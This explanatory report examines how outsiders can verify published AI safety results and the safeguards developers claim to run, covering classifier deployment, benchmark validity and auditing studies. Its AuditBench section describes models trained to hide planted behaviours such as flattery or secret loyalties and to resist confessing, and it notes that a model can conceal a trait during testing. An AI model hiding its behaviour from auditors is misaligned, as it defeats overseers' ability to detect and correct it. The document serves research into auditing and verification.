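# Verifying shared AI safety research and the safety measures running in deployed AI systems

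## What has to be verified, and why outsiders cannot simply look

Companies that train large AI models publish research on how to keep models from causing harm, and other companies may then use it. They also tell customers and governments that particular safety measures are running in their own products. Verification means checking whether either kind of claim is true. Outsiders can seldom do this because most of the evidence is on the company's own machines.

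A developer is a company that trains AI models and usually also serves them to users. A safeguard is any measure for preventing harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A verifier is anyone who checks a developer's claim, such as an auditor, a regulator, a customer or perhaps a rival developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation, which it defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, measuring how many dangerous answers a filter stops is evaluation, while confirming that customers get the same filter the company tested is verification. The paper argues for audits that include both, in which independent experts examine a developer's claims and practices with access to non-public information.

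The two sorts of statement raise different questions. One is whether a published safety result is sound and useful to anyone besides the developer that produced it. The other is whether a safeguard that a developer says it uses actually runs on real users' requests. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other, since a developer could run a weak filter on every request, or publish an excellent one without deploying it.

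### An invented example

Suppose developer A publishes a paper on an output classifier, a smaller model that scores the main model's answers so that software can block those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developer A reports that in its tests the classifier stopped nearly all such answers and rarely blocked harmless ones. Developer B, which sells a competing model, then announces that it has adopted A's classifier.

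Both companies are hypothetical, but their situation is fairly ordinary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, describes classifiers of this kind that the developer Anthropic designed for production use. Google offers a family of classifier models called ShieldGemma, and Meta offers one called Llama Guard. Following a request through B's product helps show what B's announcement would have to mean.

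### How a request passes through a production system

A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Engineers save copies of the file during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A developer may have many checkpoints of a model it sells under one name. The checkpoint that answers a given request is called the served model, and it may differ from the one the developer named or tested.

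The production system is the served model together with all the software, settings and safeguards that handle real users' requests. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a product such as ChatGPT consists of several models and components, including input and output filters, and that these change throughout the product's life.

Suppose a user of B's chat application asks how to grow a certain virus. B's software looks up what the user's account is allowed to do. Most accounts get the standard product, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes arrangements that give vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version with fewer restrictions. The software then adds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. An input classifier may also score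 the question, and if the score passes a threshold, the software can reject the request before the main model runs. Otherwise the question goes to the model or, in a product with several models, to the one the routing software selects.

The model now generates its answer a piece at a time. Developers train models on examples of refusals, and on human or automated judgments of better and worse answers, so that the model itself declines many dangerous requests. During generation, a probe can check the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output) for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. An output classifier such as A's scores the text itself. If the score is above the threshold, the software can block or alter the answer, end the session, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Afterwards, B may keep a log, which staff and automated tools can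 search for misuse that the live filters missed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's September 2026 account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists much the same layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

The classifier file is therefore only part of the safeguard. A low threshold would make B's product refuse harmless biology questions along with dangerous ones, while a high threshold would let more of the dangerous answers through. Two companies could run an identical classifier and give their users quite different protection. Coverage varies too. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design in which a probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This is a sensible way to save money, and the full design adds about 1%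 to computing costs. But the powerful classifier never processes an exchange that the probe lets through, so a customer who hears that "the classifier" covers all traffic would need to ask whether that means the probe or the more powerful classifier.

### The links that must all hold

B's one-sentence announcement makes B's product safer in the way A's paper promises only if five things are true.

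1. A's result is true. The classifier stops dangerous answers about as often as A reports, and A's tests resemble what a determined attacker would try.
2. The result carries over to B's model. A tested the classifier on answers from its own model, and B's model may phrase things differently or serve users in languages that A never tried. If A's design includes a probe, B has to train a new one, because a probe fits the activations of one particular model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining even for each new version of the same model.
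3. B installs the classifier. "Adopted" might mean that B's engineers put it into the product. It might also mean that they built something along similar lines, or that they run it in a mode that records scores and blocks nothing.
4. The classifier runs on every relevant request. B may offer the same model through a chat application, through an interface for programmers and through another company's cloud service, and the classifier may cover only some of these. Vetted users may be exempt on purpose, so somebody also has to say what "relevant" means.
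5. It still works next month. B may replace the model, or an engineer may raise the threshold after complaints from customers. Attackers also learn. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can lose effectiveness as people find new ways round them.

All five links have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the announcement as a whole has a 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, chance of holding. Proving that B installed the classifier raises that only to about 66%. The percentages are arbitrary, but the arithmetic shows why a very strong check of one link can leave a customer only slightly more confident in the announcement.

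The links also need different kinds of evidence. Evaluations help show whether A's result is true and whether it carries over. To check the installation, a verifier might ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement, produced by hardware, of the code and data a machine has loaded. Some processors can support this with a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. An attestation could establish that one of B's servers had loaded A's classifier file at a particular threshold. It would not show whether the classifier recognises dangerous biology, or whether B had sent some of its traffic to other servers.

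Results from any verification method can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

### Why the evidence stays inside the company

B could settle much of this by publishing its configuration files, deployment records and logs, but it has good commercial and security reasons not to. The weights, routing rules and training details are what a competitor would most like to have. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and its threshold could try thousands of wordings in private until one got through. Brundage and colleagues record that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because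 publishing them could assist misuse. A's research poses a similar problem, because a convincing set of test questions for a biology classifier consists of the questions the classifier exists to catch.

Privacy also limits what outsiders can inspect, because the best evidence that a safeguard runs on real traffic is the traffic itself, which consists of other people's conversations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that comprehensive logging raises privacy concerns, and that access controls without detailed monitoring may be a better fit for customers who handle sensitive or classified material. In those cases, the records a verifier would want may not exist.

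Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) accept in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, but add that these concerns become a problem when they give a developer an incentive to evade scrutiny. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding its threshold to frustrate attackers or because the setting is embarrassing, since it publishes nothing in either case.

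An outsider can use the product. As of December 2025, most third-party evaluators had only this black-box access, according to the Brundage and colleagues paper on auditing. They could send inputs and read outputs but could not inspect weights or internal computation. Black-box access is useful, but it is poorly suited to checking B's claim. If B's product declines the question about the virus, the refusal may come from the model's training, the input classifier or A's classifier, and the user may well see the same message whichever one caused it.

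Outside checks are still possible in principle. Companies in other industries routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers, who break into computer systems at the owner's request. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason to refuse access to a few qualified people under strict terms.

### Why both developers gain by overstating

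Secrecy does more damage because developers can profit from exaggeration. A gains a reputation for safety from an impressive result, and outsiders rarely learn whether a developer has softened or withheld less flattering findings. B can announce its classifier in a sentence, but running it takes computing power and leads to some refusals of harmless questions. Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier generation of its classifiers made the model somewhat more likely to refuse benign requests. If customers cannot distinguish B from a company that runs the classifier properly, B can get the same credit without doing so. Economists call the result adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the whole market, where responsible developers bear the cost of safety while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply.

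Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider several companies racing to build a similar system, with the largest reward for the first to finish. If one company cuts back on safety work to go faster, its prospects improve and its rivals' worsen, which gives them a reason to cut back as well. If they do, each company ends up in roughly the position it would have held if all had kept to their standards, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all take care but each has a reason not to. They suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised minimum safety standards in older industries. Buyers of AI systems mostly lack the information to exert such pressure, and regulators may lack it too.

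Their way out is cooperation, in the limited sense that each developer maintains an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on everything else. They list five conditions that make it more likely:

- high trust between developers
- large shared gains if all cooperate
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not
- small gains for a company that takes advantage of the others
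- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

Verification matters mainly because it helps developers trust each other. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, says that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident their competitors will too. In the example, A has an interest in knowing whether B really runs the classifier, because A is paying to run it.

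Askell and her co-authors concede that the argument assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may be false of AI. They also do not find it plausible that companies care only about profit, as the argument assumes. A company that deals with the same customers and regulators for years has a reputation to lose. But verification is needed even when companies act in good faith. Askell and her co-authors observe that developers may be over-confident about their own systems, whose failures are hard to predict. An honest B could wrongly believe that its classifier covers all traffic.

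All three contributed, with many others, to the 2020 report, which treats trust as a question of evidence. Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. They do not require mathematical proof. By this standard, "we have adopted A's classifier" is a poor claim, because B could do almost anything without making it false. "Every answer from our programming interface since 1 March has passed through version 2 of the classifier, at this threshold" is much better, because a single counterexample would refute it. The report recommends ten mechanisms for supporting such claims. They include institutional measures, such as third-party auditing and rewards for people who report flaws, and technical ones, such as secure hardware for machine learning and audit trails that record how a company developed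 and deployed a system.

Verifying safeguards after deployment was still unsolved five years later, when Reuel and colleagues catalogued the open technical problems of AI governance. They ask how anyone can verify that the model in use is the version an auditor examined, and that safety measures are in place at deployment. They add that developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them. In their 2026 survey, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 were one-off and mostly measured what models can do, and that comparatively few covered safeguards.

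## How a safety result is tested

If developer A's classifier does not work as A's paper reports, it hardly matters whether developer B installed it properly. A verifier therefore has to start with the paper. A published safety result can fail in three ways:

- Another team repeats the work and gets a different answer.
- The benchmark, meaning a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, measures something other than the property in its name.
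- The result is true of the models and attacks that the researchers tried, and false of others.

A result that passes one of these checks may still fail another. Suppose A's test set contains only direct questions about growing viruses. Any competent team could reproduce A's figures, but the classifier might still miss the same question written as a scene from a novel.

### When a second team gets a different answer

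Small choices in how a test is set up can change the result, even if nobody makes a mistake. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and checked some of the results against HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. Three models and 14 benchmarks appeared in both. The two studies ranked the models in a fairly similar order on ten of these benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. The average was only 0.25 on the other four, which required the model to write an answer that exactly matched a label. HELM had shown the models worked examples beforehand and Desai and colleagues had not, which probably affected how the models formatted their answers. Three models allow only a crude comparison, but a reader who saw only one set of scores could not have known that the ranking depended on the examples.

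A replication can also fail by chance, so a failure counts against a result only if the replication was large enough to find the effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and it is low in small tests. Suppose A's classifier stops 98% of dangerous answers and an older one stops 95%. If A tries each classifier on 200 dangerous answers, a standard significance test will detect the difference only a little more than a third of the time. A replication of the same size would therefore fail more often than not, even though A's claim is true. To raise the power to 80%, A would need roughly 600 answers for each classifier.

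### Benchmarks that track capability

A larger model usually does better on exam questions. It may also do better on a test of ethics or truthfulness simply because it understands the questions better, and its developer could then present a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of misrepresentation "safetywashing", whether or not anyone intends it, and introduces a three-step method for checking a benchmark for it.

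1. They score 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark does not count for more merely because its scores are more spread out.
2. They compute the table's first principal component, PC1. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, chosen so that the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The capability score of model *i* is (B · PC1)ᵢ: multiply each of the model's rescaled scores by the weight for that benchmark and add up the results.
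3. They score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always means safer. Then they compute the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. This statistic compares two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they have nothing to do with each other.

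A model's single capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models on the 12 benchmarks. The example scores that Ren and colleagues print range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. As a cross-check, they also correlate each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26. This correlation is usually close to the benchmark's correlation with the capability score.

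They judge what counts as a high correlation by comparison with the capability benchmarks, which correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
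| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to deliberately tricky questions | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
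| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Absence of hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent.)

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to model capability. A benchmark's name did not reliably show whether it was one of them. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern good conduct, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the sycophancy test. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider right, while the sycophancy test measures how it tends to behave. They warn against relying on even this distinction without measuring how closely a benchmark tracks capability.

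The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6% to 64%, so Discrim-Eval's true correlation could easily be above the 40% line. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, though several come from the same family. The correlations also cover only models from early 2024 and before. Ren and colleagues say that some benchmarks may have measured something distinct in earlier models and since stopped doing so, and they want researchers to repeat the measurements as training methods change.

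### Whether a capability-linked benchmark can still measure safety

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, scores on a good truthfulness test should rise with capability, and users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility. They write that when a benchmark captures a real safety property and also tracks capability, the property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers may do more good by working on something else. This advice about where to spend effort is a more modest claim than saying that the benchmark fails to measure safety.

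Ren and colleagues' own result on hazardous knowledge supports the objection. The biosecurity part of WMDP has one of the strongest correlations with capability in the study, and the correlation is negative because models that know more biology also know more dangerous biology. The benchmark is still relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues do not consider it prone to safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve the score just by building a more capable model.

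How to interpret a safety result depends on what it compares. For example, calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, so ranking models by Brier score is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. But Ren and colleagues say the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, where accuracy stays about the same.

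The same reasoning applies to developer A. If A tests one model with and without the classifier, the difference is probably due to the classifier, even if the benchmark closely tracks capability. If A compares this year's model plus the classifier with last year's model, much of the improvement may come from the new model. Requiring researchers to hold the model constant would address this, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last, because popular benchmarks attract people who simply want a higher score. In their example, early work on recognizing corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted away from them.

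### Construct validity

The problem of tests that measure the wrong thing is older than AI. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is claimed to measure. The idea arose because nobody can observe a property such as personality directly, and nobody can observe a model's harmlessness directly either.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the authors of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model then screened out papers that were plainly off the subject, which left 522. Finally, 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each paper set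 out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what it claimed. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 12.3% took their questions entirely from data that happened to be easy to get
- 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed
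- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

For safety claims, the low rate of statistical testing is perhaps the most worrying of these, because most papers give readers no way to tell a real difference from luck. Bean and colleagues add that alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, often target properties with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. Their recommendations include defining the property, checking whether the questions have leaked into the models' training data, and studying the models' errors to see whether they are of the relevant kind.

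The review has weaknesses. Two experts who independently read a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The search also missed benchmarks that developers publish without formal peer review, including many of the tests behind their safety claims. The reviewers recorded whether benchmarks followed good practice, which is only indirect evidence of their quality, because a benchmark built without any of the recommended steps could still happen to measure the right thing.

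More direct evidence comes from comparing models' scores on different benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If several benchmarks measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. This is called convergent validity. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

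Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to their 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each is meant to measure, and set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed about which models were best, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe text, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near zero or negative. A developer's claim that its model is good at refusing harmful requests may therefore be right on one refusal benchmark and wrong on another, and the developer can choose which result to publish.

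Part of the disagreement came from how the benchmarks were built. When Desai and colleagues estimated the influences of answer format and subject together, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The rankings from a multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal benchmarks in which a language model judges free answers. Desai and colleagues do not call the safety benchmarks badly made. Bias may well be several different things, so two good tests of it might disagree.

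Over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, were among those that did well. They tended strongly to rank models in the opposite order from refusal benchmarks, as their designers intended. Results on one of them, OR-Bench, correlated far more closely with other over-refusal tests than with any capability test. These findings are a practical reason to report both refusal and over-refusal scores for A's classifier, which has to block dangerous answers without blocking ordinary biology.

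### A finding that separate groups reproduced

BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Three groups with no authors in common have found that BBQ accuracy partly measures reasoning. Burnell and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in their statistical analysis of HELM scores, BBQ accuracy grouped more with reasoning tests than with bias tests. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 76.8% between capability and accuracy on the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer. Desai and colleagues tested the 2023 finding on their own set of models and found that BBQ accuracy's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning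 benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

These studies used different methods, which makes their agreement more persuasive, because a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Desai and colleagues divided their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released afterwards, and their main findings held in both groups. But the agreement has limits. On the ambiguous questions alone, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −37.3%, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of questions.

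The finding has had less influence than it deserves. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting accuracy on the answerable ones as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that developers published with a new commercial model. Developers can keep using a weak test even after replication has shown which results to trust.

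### When a result holds only for the original models and attacks

A result can replicate and use a sound benchmark, yet apply to very little. AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark, consists of questions from an ordinary language test that its designers altered with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. They tuned the alterations to fool BERT and similar models, which are now old. When Ren and colleagues tested newer chat models, AdvGLUE scores had a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for scores on the unaltered questions. The alterations seem to have made hardly any difference to what the test measured.

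Attackers go beyond the attacks in a published paper, and defences that their designers reported as strong have often failed under adaptive testing, in which the tester designs new attacks for the particular defence. A's paper is therefore more convincing if skilled people tried to beat the classifier than if A ran existing jailbreaks written for other systems. Even then, the result may not hold for B's product.

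### Tests with a known answer

Testing methods can fail as well. An investigator who finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed a fault. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. One way to check for missed faults is to plant one in a model and see which investigators find it.

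In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to find out what it was. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal computation, did considerably better than a team that had no access to the data. The game showed that outsiders can sometimes find a concealed objective, given enough access. But the teams differed in both their tools and their data, so we cannot tell how much the tools contributed. The game also tested only one model with one hidden objective, which is a very small sample.

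Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test of the same type, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary conversations, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, appear only in certain contexts.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, and others on tens of thousands of invented documents that described the behaviour. The models then often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide the behaviour, again in two ways. The milder training used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the tougher training also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for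 each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of secrecy training.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It always had an ordinary chat interface and, in most conditions, one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

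| What the investigator had besides chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Control over how the model's answer begins, or over the format of the prompt | More control over prompts than a chat window gives | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same controls, with a second model writing many varied prompts | More control over prompts than a chat window gives | 51.6–58.0% |
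| A method that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | Weights and internal computation | 22.3% |

Better access did not always produce better results. The most successful set-ups did not involve looking inside the model. They used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, some of which happened to bring out the behaviour. Giving the investigator the same controls but leaving it to write the prompts itself brought no improvement. Tools that worked inside the model did worse overall than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

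The best tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault, which the averages don't show. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations. Researchers who had tested only the models taught with documents could have concluded that the auditing problem was close to solved, and any team that repeated the experiment on the same models would have confirmed it. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault a naturally occurring one would resemble.

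Every model tested had a fault, so the results show how often the investigator missed a fault but not how often it would wrongly report one in a sound model. The tools were refined on 12 of the 56 models, and the run counts for two of the behaviours show that the results include some of those 12, which may have inflated the scores. However, a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might well find more faults.

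### A method that lost favour with its developers

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that disappointed in AuditBench. A language model represents many ideas at once in overlapping patterns of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to break those patterns into simpler components, called features, that people can interpret. If this worked well enough, an auditor might find a feature for flattery or deception and see when that feature was active.

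Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on 50 general investigative prompts, extracted the strongest features and filtered out those that did not form a coherent theme. The remaining features helped the investigator little on any type of model. Seth and Sankarapu list several other studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse on practical tasks than linear probes, a much simpler technique. In one study, the autoencoders did worse than a random baseline. Seth and Sankarapu also describe Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more pragmatic methods.

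These negative results are fairly credible because some of them come from companies that had reasons to hope sparse autoencoders would succeed. Google DeepMind had trained and released them, and Anthropic, several of whose staff worked on AuditBench, had done much to develop the method. The results aren't conclusive, though, because a more skilled user might get more out of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator may fail to use a tool, or fail to separate its useful output from noise, even when the tool does reveal something. Seth and Sankarapu also cite work, much of it from Anthropic, which suggests that looking inside models is becoming a practical way to find hidden objectives.

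The early papers on sparse autoencoders would have given another developer good reason to adopt the technique. Doubts emerged only when researchers compared it with simpler methods on practical tasks.

### Keeping results provisional

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the field should expect this kind of disappointment and plan for it. Navaie proposes treating safety results as provisional until other people have seriously tried to break them. Researchers making a major safety claim would commission at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team starts from the assumption that the result is wrong.

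Most AI papers claim that a system can do something, and one good demonstration is strong evidence for that. But a safety paper usually claims that something will not happen. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous answers, Navaie would say that the 0.1% it misses contains most of the information, and the team that built the filter has the least incentive to look for more failures.

Requirements would depend on the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work would have to label their conjectures and keep a list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe, such as A's claim about its classifier, would need hostile testing or an independent replication. If B then cited A's paper to justify releasing a product, the full eight-principle code would apply, including its rules on publishing negative results and disclosing conflicts of interest.

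The proposal allows a developer such as A to delay publishing sensitive material, such as its most dangerous test questions, or to share it only with approved replicators. A committee with at least one outside member would have to approve the restriction, and a public log would record that the restriction exists and when it will next be reviewed. To stop authors from choosing friendly examiners, a lottery would select some major claims for outside verification.

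The evidence that the field needs such rules is suggestive at best. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The statistical upper limit for the true rate is 27.8%. But the sample was small, one person did all the coding, and a paper cannot cite a replication done after it appears. The pilot is therefore probably better evidence about checking before publication than about checking in general. A second exercise scored eight influential papers against the eight principles. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but Navaie's own table gives averages of 0.75 or 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups. Navaie acknowledges that no one has yet shown that papers which follow the code are more reliable, and proposes trials to find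 out.

The proposal would also cost money, though Navaie gives no total. The expenses include preparing data and code for outsiders, paying the independent team, and the time spent on committees and red-team exercises. Some checks are cheap. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips to study 56 benchmarks, and they suggest that the author of a new benchmark could test it for much less by reusing their data. Hostile replication of a safeguard would probably cost more, because it depends on skilled people inventing attacks, unless AI agents can do part of the work.

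Hostile testing also puts a developer behind rivals that skip it, the same collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Navaie suggests three ways to change the incentives. Conferences could refuse major safety claims that lack outside verification, regulators and large customers could ask for it, and funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. A funder that spends $20 million a year on safety research would reserve $1–2 million, but it is hard to say how many claims that would cover without an estimate of what one hostile replication costs.

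## What a shared result is worth to another developer

Hostile replication could confirm that developer A's classifier works as A reports. Developer B would still have to decide whether to install it, and the classifier may add nothing if B already has something as good.

The value of a result to an adopter is the reduction it brings in the adopter's risk, less its cost in delay, computing and wrongly refused requests, compared with what the adopter would have done anyway. In symbols:

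V = (H₀ − H₁) − (C₁ − C₀)

H is the harm the adopter expects its product to cause over a year, and C is the yearly cost of its safeguards. The subscript 1 means the company adopts the result, and 0 means it carries on with its own plans. A safety paper usually compares the author's model with and without the new safeguard instead.

### A's improvement and B's improvement

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A's paper reports that the classifier raised the share of dangerous answers blocked from 60% to 95%. B's own filter already blocks 90%, and adding A's classifier raises that to 93%. Without any filter, each company's model would give 10,000 dangerous answers a year, each doing $1,000 of harm on average. The classifier costs either company $350,000 a year: $200,000 for computing, $100,000 for delay, and $50,000 for wrongly refusing 10,000 harmless requests.

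| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share blocked, before and after | 60%, then 95% | 90%, then 93% |
| Extra dangerous answers blocked | 3,500 | 300 |
| Harm avoided | $3,500,000 | $300,000 |
| Added cost | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Value | $3,150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Harm per answer at which the classifier pays for itself | $100 | about $1,170 |

B would lose money by acting on A's paper, even though the paper is accurate. That conclusion assumes that a dangerous answer does $1,000 of harm on average, a figure nobody knows how to estimate well. Most dangerous answers probably lead to nothing, but a very few might contribute to a catastrophe, so the average depends almost entirely on the rare cases. At $2,000 per answer, B would gain $250,000. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful to B, because it gives the average harm above which the classifier is worth having.

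A's classifier stops 95% of dangerous answers, but adding it to B's filter raises the share B stops by only three points, from 90% to 93%. If the classifier also stopped 95% of the dangerous answers that get past B's filter, B would reach 99.5%. At 93%, it stops only 30% of them. This is plausible because the answers B's filter misses are the hard ones, and the two companies may well have trained their filters on similar examples. B can't learn from A's paper how much the filters overlap, so it has to test A's classifier on the dangerous answers that B's filter misses.

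The value to B also depends on its other plans. If B's engineers were about to finish an upgrade that would have taken the company to 92% anyway, the value of A's classifier is one percentage point, or 100 answers, plus whatever B saves by cancelling the upgrade. Negative results can be valuable for the same reason. The disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders were worth a good deal to developers planning to base their audits on that method, but very little to others.

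Most of the harm in the formula falls on people outside the company. If B counts only its own lawsuits and lost reputation, it may estimate the harm per answer as below the break-even point and reject a classifier that the public would want it to run. A third developer with no filter might gain even more than A did. The value of a result therefore depends on who adopts it, and its value to an adopter can differ from its value to society.

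### Free-riding and weak contributions

If developers pooled their safety research, each would have a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose there are six developers, and a good study costs its author $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of the six, including the author. If all six contribute a study, each receives $1.8 million of benefit, a net gain of $800,000. A developer that contributes nothing while the other five contribute gains $1.5 million. If all six reason this way, the pool is empty. This is free-riding, a form of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

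If the pool required one study a year from every member, a member could submit a weak study that costs $100,000 and helps nobody. It would still end up $1.4 million ahead if the others did good work. Weak studies will get cheaper to produce as AI systems write more of the research. The members would need some way to tell good contributions from weak ones, which is hard for several reasons.

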